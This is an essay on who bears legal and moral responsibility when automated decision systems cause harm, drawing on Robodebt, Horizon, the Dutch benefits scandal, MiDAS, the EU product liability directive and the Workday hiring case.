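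Warnings can also go unnoticed in large organisations without anyone hiding them. One senior official in the Robodebt inquiries received an average of 4,000 emails a month, or about 190 each working day. Reading them at two minutes each would have taken more than six hours a day. According to the Australian Public Service Commission, junior staff sometimes forwarded important messages without saying why they mattered, and took a senior leader's silence as approval. The junior official then believed she had raised an alarm that her boss didn't know about. The investigators did not accept being busy as a defence, because senior officials can delegate work and set priorities, and remain accountable for what they delegate.

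The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's problem to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Teams build programs from parts that other teams wrote, so a fault may lie in how two parts fit together rather than in either one. She described three further barriers to accountability. Programmers regard bugs as inevitable, which makes the harm look like bad luck. People blame the computer itself. Companies claim ownership of their software but disclaim liability for it. Horizon's bugs were not deliberate, but anyone at Fujitsu who knew of them and let others rely on the figures could no longer call the harm bad luck.

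### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described failures for which nobody can be blamed, unlike the problem of many hands, in which there are too many people to blame. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), he argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it. Someone who programs a fixed rule can do both. But if a machine keeps learning while in use, its makers no longer determine the rules it follows, and neither do its users. Matthias concluded that nobody can fairly be blamed when such a machine harms someone, and that society must either give up these machines or accept the gap in responsibility.

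Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose a weapon chooses by itself to bomb soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmer can say she did not make that choice, and the commander can say he never ordered it. Punishing the machine would be pointless, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thought a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

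A benefits agency could face a milder version of this problem. Its model might learn to associate frequent helpline calls with fraud, a connection that nobody chose or expected.

But an agency can foresee that a model will make mistakes without foreseeing each one. In the earlier example of an agency that refuses 8,000 people a month, 400 of them wrongly, nobody can predict which 400. A manager who has tested the model still knows that about one refusal in twenty is wrong, and one who hasn't tested it is aware that she doesn't know the error rate. Either manager could delay the launch or add a check, which gives them enough control to be responsible for many of the errors.

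Johannes Himmelreich defends a related view in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019). A commander who decides whether to send a robot into a village can control whether villagers die, even if he does not control which targets the robot picks. Himmelreich thinks this control can be enough to make the commander responsible for the deaths.

These replies do not cover harms that careful testing would have missed. If the manager did everything she reasonably could, perhaps nobody deserves blame, as when a well-tested drug has a very rare side effect. The agency can still owe the victim an explanation and compensation.

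Daniel Tigard builds on that distinction in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). Holding someone responsible can mean judging her character, asking for her reasons, or imposing a penalty, and we can do one without the others. An official who could not have foreseen an error can still explain why she chose the system and what she'll change. Tigard concludes that our ordinary practices are flexible enough to deal with learning machines. He may be right, but people may not use those practices, and an explanation with no possible penalty will not satisfy many people who lost their homes.

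John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Suppose two patients have equally strong claims to the last intensive care bed. Whoever decides must wrong one of them, and may carry the guilt for years. Leaving the choice to a machine could spare people that burden. The argument is reasonable for choices with no right answer, but most failures in benefits and lending don't involve such choices. The man whose benefit stopped was entitled to the money, and nobody had to choose between him and someone else.

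Christian List looks to the organisation instead. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he compares AI systems with companies and governments, which can also form judgements and act on them without being human. His earlier work with Philip Pettit explains how a group can make a decision that none of its members supports. Suppose an agency launches a system only if it is lawful, accurate and affordable, and three officials vote on each condition separately. Each official thinks only one condition fails, and each picks a different one. Every condition therefore passes two to one, and the agency launches the system even though all three officials believe it should not.

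Blaming any one voter for the launch would be unfair, since each voted honestly. But the agency had the information and power to decide differently, for instance by asking for a final vote. List thinks an organisation like this can be responsible in its own right, and that nobody should use AI for high-stakes decisions unless someone able to bear the responsibility has accepted it.

The drawback of blaming only the organisation is that an official who lied on its behalf loses nothing. An organisation can't feel shame, and a public agency pays its penalties with taxpayers' money. It can also change its name. The Department of Human Services, which ran Robodebt, is now called Services Australia.

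### The nearest human

Blame can also fall on someone who had very little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

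One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which many people blame on human error. A valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape. A light in the control room led the operators to think the valve was shut, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators made mistakes, but the control room's designers had made those mistakes much more likely.

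The postmasters fit the description even better. They had to answer for the shortfalls Horizon showed, but could not inspect or correct the software. As long as people believed the postmasters were stealing, nobody had to ask whether the software worked.

The Cigna doctor who denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month is a less clear case. Unlike the postmasters, who could not override Horizon, she had the authority to approve a claim. If Cigna would have let her spend ten minutes on a file, she shares the blame for not reading it. But if it would have replaced her with someone faster, much more of the blame belongs to the managers who set the pace.

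In the Robodebt case too, the Australian Public Service Commission describes very senior officials "deflecting and pointing the finger" at their peers, bosses and junior staff. They failed to shift the blame, at least in the cases where the investigators published names.

### Robodebt: who answered for what

The royal commission put its referrals of individuals in a sealed chapter of its July 2023 report to avoid prejudicing later court cases. It referred five officials and Scott Morrison to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. Morrison was social services minister in 2015 and later became prime minister. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) lists the other bodies that received referrals, including the federal police, a legal professional body and the public service. Each body applied its own test, so the same conduct could lead to different results.

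| Forum | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Public Service Commission (2024) | Did this person breach the code of conduct, deliberately or not? | 12 of 16 people, 97 breaches |
| National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) | Did this person probably act corruptly? | Two of six people |
| Criminal court | Does admissible evidence prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt? | Neither of the two referred to prosecutors |

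The public service inquiry had the easiest test to meet, because a sincere belief that one is acting properly is no defence under the code. Of the 97 breaches, 42 were failures of care and diligence, and 38 were failures to uphold the service's values or reputation. Only 17 involved a lack of honesty and integrity or false or misleading information. The total is higher than the number of separate failings, because a single failing could breach several parts of the code.

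The Australian Public Service Commission named only two of the twelve, both former secretaries (the most senior officials) of the Department of Human Services. Kathryn Campbell led it until September 2017 and committed 12 breaches, arising from six failings. In 2017 she did not make sure the department sought legal advice on the scheme. She also let it resume averaging that August, when she knew or should have known that the resulting debts might be wrong. She allowed a culture in which staff could not properly raise problems, including aggressive behaviour by a deputy secretary.

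Renée Leon, her successor, was found to have committed 13 breaches. In March 2019 she told the Ombudsman that the department's legal position was "not uncertain", and did not correct this after receiving further legal advice. She was also too slow to get the Solicitor-General's opinion, pass it on and stop the averaging. Leon rejected the findings and said she had acted with integrity. She had inherited the scheme, and the royal commission acknowledged that she was the first to take steps to end it. However, the commission doubted that the scheme would have lasted much longer without her.

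Neither woman could receive a penalty, because the law allows sanctions only against current employees. For five years they must disclose the breaches, if asked, when they apply for public service work. Parliament had to change the law in August 2024 before the inquiry into them could finish, because some former agency heads had argued that nobody had the power to investigate them. Four people who still worked in the service received sanctions ranging from reprimands and fines to demotion, and one retired before a penalty took effect. Some of those who had already left would probably have lost their jobs if they had stayed.

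The other ten remain anonymous. The commissioner reasoned that people whose conduct would not have justified dismissal could lose their current jobs if they were named. That is fair to them, but a person who received a false debt still cannot find out from these findings who failed to check it.

### The refusal to investigate

In April 2024, the anti-corruption commission decided not to investigate any of the six people referred to it. It said it was unlikely to find significant new evidence, according to SBS's *Robodebt referrals will not be pursued by federal corruption watchdog*. Hundreds of members of the public complained. The inspector who oversees the commission found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, then reconsidered the decision and found that the commission should investigate all six. The investigation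 began in April 2025, 21 months after the referrals.

The prediction about new evidence was half right. The National Anti-Corruption Commission demanded more documents from the departments and mostly received copies of what it already had. But it questioned the six and 33 other witnesses in private over 35 days of hearings, and some of them said things they had not told the royal commission. Those answers were important to both findings of corruption, but they were the part of the evidence that prosecutors could not use.

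### Two deceptions

Mark Withnell was a general manager at the Department of Human Services, which wanted to recover debts by averaging income. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, had insisted that the way income was calculated could not change without new legislation. On 27 February 2015, the day after a senior colleague had heard this, Withnell told two Social Services officials that the revised plan would involve no averaging. He also rewrote the proposal for a Cabinet committee to match what he had told them.

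The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that he knew this was false, partly because the numbers made no sense otherwise. His department could investigate fewer than 30,000 cases a year by hand. The plan called for about 867,000 over three years, or 289,000 a year, nearly ten times as many. Without automatic averaging, the department would have needed far more staff, which would have eliminated the promised savings of A$1.2 billion.

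Withnell told the royal commission that the department had abandoned averaging, but later said he had expected staff to average only as a last resort, after a full manual investigation. The anti-corruption commission rejected both accounts. It did not find that he meant to deceive the Cabinet committee, because his own staff might have persuaded him that the scheme needed no new law.

His reason was probably exhaustion. Witnesses said his superior, deputy secretary Malisa Golightly, who has since died, bullied subordinates and would not accept bad news. The commission thought it most likely that she had told him to solve the problem and that he had chosen the lie himself. It added that an order from her would not have excused him. Pressure of this kind reduces a person's control, and the commission accepted that it might lessen his moral blame.

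The second deception came two years later. In February 2017 the Ombudsman asked the Department of Social Services for any legal advice it had on averaging. The department had advice from 2014 that cast doubt on whether averaging was lawful, and advice from 2017 that it could be used as a last resort. A draft reply written at 11 a.m. on 23 February mentioned both. The reply sent at 4.21 p.m. included only the favourable 2017 advice.

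Nobody could remember who had removed the 2014 advice. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary, told the royal commission that she did not recall doing it, but conceded in later hearings that she probably had. When the Ombudsman asked again, he received the advice with the explanation that the plan had since changed. Wilson approved that explanation on 1 March. The commission found that she knew it was false and had reason to fear severe criticism if anyone discovered how her department had come to accept the scheme.

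Both findings concern what one official told another, and nobody has had to prove that either deception caused a particular false debt. The National Anti-Corruption Commission held that Withnell's conduct was corrupt whether or not it had misled anyone, so it did not have to establish that a truthful answer would have stopped the scheme. A truthful answer might have done so, since the commission thought it very likely that competent, independent legal advice in 2015 would have prevented the scheme from being approved without new legislation.

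### Why neither case went to prosecutors

The offence that the anti-corruption commission considered most serious, dishonestly influencing a public official, carried up to five years in prison. The commission would have referred both people to prosecutors if the admissible evidence had been strong enough. Witnesses at its hearings have to answer even if the answer incriminates them, but a criminal court cannot use that answer against them. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that this rule lets investigators reach the truth without forcing people to convict themselves.

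In Wilson's case, a jury would not hear her concession that she had probably removed the 2014 advice. It would know that the advice had disappeared from the reply between 11 a.m. and 4.21 p.m. and that several people had worked on the draft, so it could reasonably doubt that she had removed it. A written record of who made the change, and why, might have settled the matter without a confession.

The public therefore knows more about the two deceptions than a criminal trial might have revealed, but the only punishment is the damage to two reputations. Withnell and Wilson had both retired by the time the findings appeared, 11 years after the first deception and nine after the second.

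### The minister and the scheme as a whole

The anti-corruption commission found that Morrison had not acted corruptly. In February 2015 he approved further work on the plan after reading a brief that, according to the royal commission, said averaging would require a change in the law. The proposal he took to the Cabinet committee on 25 March mentioned neither averaging nor any legal obstacle. The royal commission raised the possibility that he had dishonestly avoided asking an obvious question.

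The National Anti-Corruption Commission disagreed. The proposal was one of 51 from his portfolio, and the committee met for four to six hours at a time over several weeks. Ministers working at that pace have to trust the departments that checked the documents. The commission also accepted his evidence that he had never asked officials to avoid legislation, and found that other witnesses supported it.

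Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, said that the NACC's findings cleared him of misleading Cabinet. Monash Lens objects that a careful minister can always say "I was not advised" and leave officials with the blame. The NACC's reasoning is a good defence against the charge of dishonesty, but a weaker one against the milder criticism that a minister who had read about a legal obstacle in February could have asked in March how his department had removed it.

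Everyone in this chain could blame someone else. Morrison relied on the departments. Wilson said she had relied in 2015 on a spoken assurance from Golightly, which nobody wrote down. Withnell's lawyers argued that he had acted on the instructions of Golightly, who could no longer give her side. Thompson's method still worked reasonably well. It distinguished Withnell, who lied, from the officials who misunderstood the law. It also distinguished Campbell, who did not get advice, from those who had raised concerns and been ignored.

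But it did not identify anyone responsible for the whole scheme. The public service investigators wrote that "no person is singularly accountable" for it, and described many individual failings that together became a systemic one. The anti-corruption commission examined only particular events in 2015, 2017 and 2018. It agreed with many of the royal commission's criticisms of serious maladministration, but noted that maladministration is usually not corruption. It quoted a judge in the first class action, who wrote that one should usually prefer a "stuff-up" to a conspiracy as an explanation.

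The three inquiries also disagreed about Campbell. The royal commission found that she was knowingly involved in misleading the Cabinet committee, stopped work on a request for legal advice, and told consultants not to deliver a report. The public service inquiry did not uphold those allegations, and the anti-corruption commission found no corrupt conduct. Treating any one inquiry's findings about a person as conclusive is therefore risky.

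None of this is evidence for Matthias's gap, because averaging was a fixed rule with predictable errors, and officials had legal advice against it before the scheme began. Responsibility was hard to trace because the work was divided, records were missing and time had passed. A system that learns from data could also create a real responsibility gap, but an inquiry would first have to rule out the ordinary failures that were enough to produce Robodebt.

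When the government agreed to the second settlement in September 2025, Cassandra Goldie, head of the Australian Council of Social Service, said that the people who designed and authorised the scheme had not been held to account, according to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*. The March 2026 findings partly address that complaint. Little more may follow, since Gallagher, Rowland and Plibersek said in *Statement on the NACC’s Operation Myrtleford report* that the investigations that followed the royal commission were complete.

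### The Horizon police investigation

In Britain, criminal charges remain possible. The High Court judge who ruled on Horizon in 2019 was so concerned about the evidence Fujitsu employees had given in earlier trials that he referred it to the Director of Public Prosecutions. The Metropolitan Police began an investigation in 2020, which later grew into a national operation with about 100 officers. By mid-2025, police had identified seven suspects and were looking at dozens of others. They did not expect any trial before 2027, which would be 27 years after some of the first postmasters went to court.

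The main offences under investigation, perjury and perverting the course of justice, also involve deception, so a prosecutor would have to prove that a particular person knowingly misled a court or helped to do so. Installing faulty software, or trusting it for too long, is neither offence. England has no time limit for prosecuting these offences, but witnesses may die or forget what happened before a case reaches trial.

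Part of the delay comes from treating the people under suspicion fairly. The police planned to take account of the public inquiry's final report before asking prosecutors to decide on charges. The inquiry must warn anyone it intends to criticise significantly and give them a chance to reply. These steps are sensible, but together they add years to the wait for postmasters who are already old.

Some consequences came sooner because they didn't require a court. Paula Vennells, a former chief executive of the Post Office, lost her CBE, a national honour, in February 2024 for bringing the honours system into disrepute. This was a public rebuke, but it didn't establish who knew about the bugs.

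### Political responsibility in the Netherlands

Dutch politicians gave up their posts much faster. Menno Snel, the junior finance minister in charge of the benefits, resigned in December 2019. When the cabinet resigned in January 2021, Eric Wiebes, who had held Snel's post earlier, left office at once. Lodewijk Asscher, a former social affairs minister, resigned as leader of the Labour Party.

A Dutch minister answers to parliament for the ministry's work, including mistakes the minister did not know about. This avoids the long argument over who told whom that took up so much of the Australian inquiries. It also means a resignation reveals little about what the minister personally did, and nothing about the officials who ran the system.

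In January 2021, the Dutch public prosecution service decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax administration. Dutch law protects the central state from prosecution, so prosecutors would have had to convict individuals who worked under rules, the harshest of which parliament had made and the courts had approved.

The second parliamentary inquiry, which reported in 2024, found that the legislature, the government and the judiciary had all failed the parents. That is probably true, but it is the kind of shared verdict that Thompson distrusted, because it doesn't distinguish a member of parliament who voted for a harsh law from an official who ignored its victims.

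The most visible political penalty, the resignation of Prime Minister Mark Rutte and his cabinet, did not last. Two months later, Rutte led his party to first place in the general election. He formed another government and stayed in office until July 2024.

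## Which organisation pays, and for how long it can be sued

Nobody has gone to prison over Robodebt, but the Australian government has refunded the debts and paid compensation. A court can make an organisation pay without finding any individual guilty. It can hold an employer liable for its staff's careless work, usually even if nobody can say which employee made the mistake, and it can order an agency to return money it had no right to collect. Many legislatures have gone further for defective products, making the manufacturer pay however careful it was.

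These claims differ in what the person harmed must prove and in how long she has to bring them.

### What a claimant has to prove

| Claim | What she must prove | What she need not prove | What she can usually win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The organisation owed her a duty of care, was careless, and so caused a loss the law compensates | That anyone meant harm | Damages |
| Strict product liability | A defective product injured her or damaged her property or data | Carelessness | Damages |
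| Discrimination, where a neutral practice has unequal effects | The practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage | Intent | Lost pay, or a change in the practice |
| Unjust enrichment | The organisation took her money without a legal basis | Carelessness | The money back |
| Judicial review | The decision was unlawful | Carelessness or loss | Annulment, seldom damages |

Negligence applies most widely. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of judges and lawyers, published a legal statement on harm caused by AI, summarised in SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). The panel concluded that people who use AI carelessly are likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. Developers of software for one specific task may often owe a duty of care too. Makers of general-purpose models are less likely to be liable for harm from uses they could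 not have foreseen. Nobody can be liable for an AI system's conduct in the way an employer is liable for an employee's, because the system is not a legal person, but an employer can be liable for an employee who uses it negligently.

The law firm Stevens & Bolton points out that the statement does not cover public authorities' use of AI. The statement therefore offers little help to the man whose housing benefit stopped. He would have to show what a careful agency would have done and that this would have saved his benefit. Even then, when a financial loss does not result from injury or property damage, English courts compensate it only in limited circumstances.

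Discrimination law avoids some of these problems. Suppose software passes 200 of 1,000 younger applicants to an employer but only 100 of 1,000 equally qualified older ones. The older applicants can challenge the software without showing that anyone disliked older people, though the employer may answer that the software is a reasonable way to choose staff. About 100 of the 900 rejected older applicants would have been passed on at the younger applicants' rate, but nobody can say which 100. So even if they prove that the software harmed older applicants as a group, each of the 900 has only about an 11 per cent chance of having been harmed.

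A fixed rule is much easier to deal with. Masaar's *Digital Decisions, Tangible Consequences* (2026) describes a suit in which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission alleged that iTutorGroup's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company settled the case, which involved more than 200 qualified applicants, for $365,000 in 2023. If the allegation was right, everyone rejected under the rule could cite the same cause.

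Unjust enrichment and judicial review require the least proof, but they give the claimant less. If a Robodebt recipient paid a false debt of A$2,000 and lost A$3,000 by selling her car in a hurry, unjust enrichment would return the A$2,000. To recover the A$3,000, she would need another claim, such as negligence.

### Software as a product

The EU has rewritten its strict liability rules with software in mind. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council, 2024) replaces a 1985 law for products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The 1985 law still covers earlier products.

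Software now counts as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, and so does a company that builds software for its own use. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity.

Suppose a hospital's software ranks a woman with stroke symptoms as non-urgent, and the delay leaves her disabled. She still has to prove that the software was defective and caused her injury, but if she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the directive lets the court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results. The court can protect trade secrets and, where proportionate, require the manufacturer to present the material in a form she can understand.

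If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the software was defective. It also presumes a defect if the software did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if it malfunctioned obviously in normal use. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused any injury typical of such a defect. If the technology is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, she need only show that the software was likely defective or that the defect likely caused her injury. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions.

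The manufacturer has to disclose only the evidence it has. If it lawfully deleted the logs after six months, it may have nothing to hand over, and a court might not treat that as a refusal to disclose.

A manufacturer is normally not liable if the defect probably arose after the product left its hands. It cannot use this defence if, while it still controls the software, the defect comes from its own updates or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Victims would then bear some of the harm in Matthias's responsibility gap. But a developer cannot rely on its own ignorance, because the test is whether anyone could have discovered the defect.

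### Why most wrong decisions fall outside it

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) provides compensation for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data files. According to its recitals (the law's explanatory introduction), purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not by themselves create liability.

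This excludes most of the decisions in the earlier sections. The woman refused a loan because of a car debt she had repaid has lost money or an opportunity, as has a job applicant whom software rejected because of her age. The man whose housing benefit stopped could try to claim if he developed clinical depression, but he would have to persuade a court that the benefits software was "defective", which is a test of safety. If he succeeded, the directive would let him recover earnings he lost through the depression, but not the missing benefit.

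In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped with some of these cases. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and would have presumed that a proven fault had caused the software's harmful output. The directive could have covered a person discriminated against by recruitment software. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and the law firm Ashurst describes it as scrapped.

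Claimants can still rely on national negligence and discrimination laws and on the GDPR. Article 82 of the GDPR lets people claim compensation for harm, including distress, caused by a breach of the regulation. To avoid liability, the organisation must prove that it was not responsible for the event that caused the harm. The Uber drivers plan to bring such a claim as a class action. But a wrong decision does not always breach data protection law, and the claimant must still prove her loss.

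### National laws are not all ready

Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by around August, and twelve others had drafts, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany published its act on 27 October. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland still had no published draft on 4 December, although its government said it would meet the deadline.

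A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. If a country misses the deadline, someone injured there by new software may therefore have to rely on the old law or sue the state for the delay.

National laws also differ, although the directive leaves countries few choices. Finland does not let manufacturers use the limits of scientific knowledge as a defence. Under the directive, a court can ease a claimant's burden of proof if she faces "excessive" difficulty in proving her case. Finland and Sweden propose to drop the word "excessive", but Reed Smith doubts that the directive permits this.

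According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), German courts will be able to order third parties, such as suppliers and regulators, to disclose evidence. This could help a claimant who needs evidence held by a subcontractor. But the court will not presume a defect if a third party refuses, and third parties may withhold their trade secrets.

Northern Ireland must adopt the directive under its post-Brexit arrangements, but had made no significant progress by September, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). In the rest of the UK, strict liability still generally covers AI only when it is built into a physical product. In October, the Law Commission opened a consultation on extending strict liability to software and AI systems. Its main proposals, in *Product liability*, would extend the damage covered to psychiatric harm and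 lost data, but not to purely financial loss. The Commission expects to make final recommendations in late 2027.

### When the clock starts

A limitation period can start when the wrong decision is made, when the harm occurs or when the victim discovers what happened. If an error stays hidden for years, the start date can matter more than the length of the period.

Michigan's courts had to decide when the time limit for suing began in a case over MiDAS, the unemployment system that wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. The state's unemployment agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he had committed fraud. It took his tax refunds in June 2015, and he sued in September. State law gave him six months from "the happening of the event giving rise to the cause of action" to file his claim or give notice of it. The Court of Appeals counted the six months from the fraud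 notices and held that he was too late.

The Michigan Supreme Court reversed that ruling in April 2019. Bauserman claimed that the state had taken his property without due process, and the court held that no such violation occurred until the state actually took the property. He and a second plaintiff had therefore acted in time, but a third had not, because the agency first took his money more than six months before he acted.

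This rule protects people who never received the fraud notice, since they will notice a missing tax refund. But the time limit can run out before they learn that the software was at fault. Someone whose money the agency first took in March 2014 had until September 2014 to act, about a year before the agency said that staff would start double-checking the system's findings.

In July 2022 the court ruled four to three that the plaintiffs could seek damages from the state itself for violating Michigan's constitution, and that they did not have to identify an official who was personally to blame. The state settled that October, after the plaintiffs had spent seven years establishing that they could sue.

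The EU directive gives people longer. A claimant has three years from the day she knew, or should reasonably have known, of the damage, the defect and the identity of someone liable for it. If she knows a hospital's software failed but cannot find out who made it, the three years may not have started. But a court might decide she should have known once newspapers had reported the fault.

The right to sue also ends ten years after the product reached the market, whether or not anyone has discovered the defect. The limit rises to 25 years if the injured person could not sue in time because the injury was slow to appear. That exception seems to cover a hidden injury but not a hidden cause. If a wrong decision made someone ill at once but the software's part in it stayed unknown for 11 years, the wording offers no extension.

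### One error on a timeline

Suppose a developer puts benefits software on the market in January 2027. In March it wrongly decides that a man was overpaid, in May the agency begins taking money from him, and that summer he becomes clinically depressed. The rules below come from different legal systems, so no one person could use them all, but applying each to these dates shows how differently he would fare.

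| Claim | Expires if he learns of the fault in September 2031 | Expires if he learns in September 2046 |
|---|---|---|
| Judicial review, England | June 2027 | June 2027 |
| Claim against the state for money taken, Michigan | November 2027 | November 2027 |
| Negligence causing financial loss, England | September 2034 | March 2042 |
| Product liability for the depression, EU | September 2034 | January 2037 |

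In England, a claimant has at most three months to apply for judicial review, although a court can extend this. A claimant who suffers financial loss through negligence has six years from the loss to sue or, if later, three years from when they could have discovered the facts. The claim expires 15 years after the careless act, even if the loss has not yet been discovered.

If he learns of the fault after four and a half years, he can still bring the two claims that allow for late discovery. If he learns of it after 19 years, as one of the first Horizon defendants did, all four claims have expired.

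Software that changes every month can also acquire a fault late in the ten-year period. Under the directive, a substantial modification starts a new period, but the change generally has to be one that the original risk assessment did not foresee and that alters or increases the danger. Ordinary retraining may not qualify. If the developer's January 2027 product acquires a fault through retraining in 2035, someone injured in January 2036 could have only a year to sue. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) raised the same problem with Britain's ten-year limit, and the commission now proposes to restart the period after a substantial modification.

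Time limits exist because witnesses forget and documents disappear, and because companies and their insurers need to know when old risks have ended. These reasons are weaker when the defendant controlled the evidence and the claimant could not have known about the fault. English law partly allows for this by delaying the start of the ordinary limitation periods when a defendant has deliberately concealed the facts. But the claimant has to prove the concealment, which can be as hard as proving the original error.

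### How new evidence reopened the Robodebt settlement

A settlement normally ends a dispute even if better evidence turns up later. The Robodebt class action relied on unjust enrichment and negligence, and neither claim required proof that officials knew the scheme was unlawful. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia judge who approved the first settlement thought the recipients could prove that ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable. He saw little evidence that they actually knew it was unlawful.

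The royal commission then obtained documents that the recipients' lawyers had never seen. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement*, the lawyers had no access to these documents because they were not relevant to the claims in the original case. Claims that don't require victims to prove guilt can therefore keep evidence of guilt out of court, which can prevent victims from getting extra compensation for deliberate wrongdoing.

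In 2024 two recipients, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, asked for more time to appeal against the settlement, about three years after the usual 28-day deadline. They could not bring a new case because the settlement bound everyone in the class who had not opted out. They argued that the settlement was unfair in light of the new evidence and asked the court to set it aside, which would have allowed new claims within the old action.

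The government agreed to pay more before a judge ruled on that argument, and the court approved the new settlement in June 2026. The case shows that late evidence can pressure a government, but it gives other claimants no ruling to rely on. The new settlement also took a royal commission, which victims of a smaller scheme are unlikely to get.

Reopening the case was expensive. A litigation funder had shared the cost and the risk of losing, and according to the court's notice, the funder would seek A$71.25 million, 15 per cent of the compensation. Some people gained nothing because their debts rested entirely on income details they had supplied after a notice. They could not claim for those debts but were still bound by the settlement. A good argument against reopening settlements often is that a defendant that expects to pay twice will offer less the first time. This argument is weaker when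 the defendant held the missing evidence all along.

### Suing the company that made the software

When an employer uses another company's software to screen applicants, each company can say the other is responsible. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the most advanced American case on this problem, job applicants are suing the software supplier, Workday. Derek Mobley says that employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, and that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

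American employment discrimination law applies to employers and their agents. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* recounts that, before ruling, the judge asked the parties about a hypothetical supplier that sells software it knows rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college. If only employers could be liable, an employer that did not know about the filter might not have discriminated intentionally, and the law would not cover the supplier.

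The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) allowed part of the case against Workday to continue. The judge held that Workday could be liable as an agent if employers had delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting applicants, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024). She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those based on unequal effects, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. In June 2026 she also let disability claims and claims under California law proceed, including for applicants and jobs outside the state, according to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit*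 (2026).

None of these rulings establishes that the software discriminated. The current dispute is whether applicants can sue together. In May 2025 the judge provisionally let people bring the age claims as a group, and more than 15,000 have joined. The plaintiffs also want to represent nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, they argue that Workday applied the same screening logic across its customers, so a court can decide once whether that logic has unequal effects.

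On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to reject the classes and break up the age group. In filings summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says that two different companies built the three disputed features, that each customer decides whether to switch them on, and that there is no evidence the features scored most of the 15,000 people. A hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

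The last argument is serious, because a person cannot have lost a job through a feature that the employer never used. Workday also says that applicants report the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that did not. This argument is weaker, because most job applications end in rejection or silence. A tool could halve older applicants' chances of success from 4 per cent to 2 per cent, and nearly all of them would still report the same outcome. Detecting the difference requires comparing success rates by age, and Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include age.

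If Workday wins, applicants can still sue individually, but few would pay for experts to examine a hiring system over one lost job. The company could then escape most claims without showing that its tools were fair.

### Dividing the bill

If both the developer and the deployer are liable, legal rules determine how much each owes. Suppose a job applicant wins $100,000, and a court considers the developer 70 per cent at fault and the employer that deployed the system 30 per cent. If each pays only its own share and the developer is bankrupt, she receives $30,000. If she can demand the full amount from either, she receives $100,000 and the employer bears the developer's unpaid $70,000.

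Colorado's new act divides liability by relative fault when someone sues under the state's anti-discrimination laws over a decision that software materially influenced. A developer is generally not liable if the deployer used the software outside its intended or documented purpose, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). For example, if an employer rejected applicants using software sold only for scheduling interviews, the employer alone would usually be liable.

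The act also stops companies from undoing this division by contract. A large supplier could use an indemnity clause, which is a promise to cover another party's losses, to make small employers pay for any discrimination its software causes. Colorado will void such clauses if they cover a party's own conduct or shift its liability for discrimination. The supplier then has a reason to test its product even if its customers have no bargaining power. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine warned that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the act beyond January 2027.

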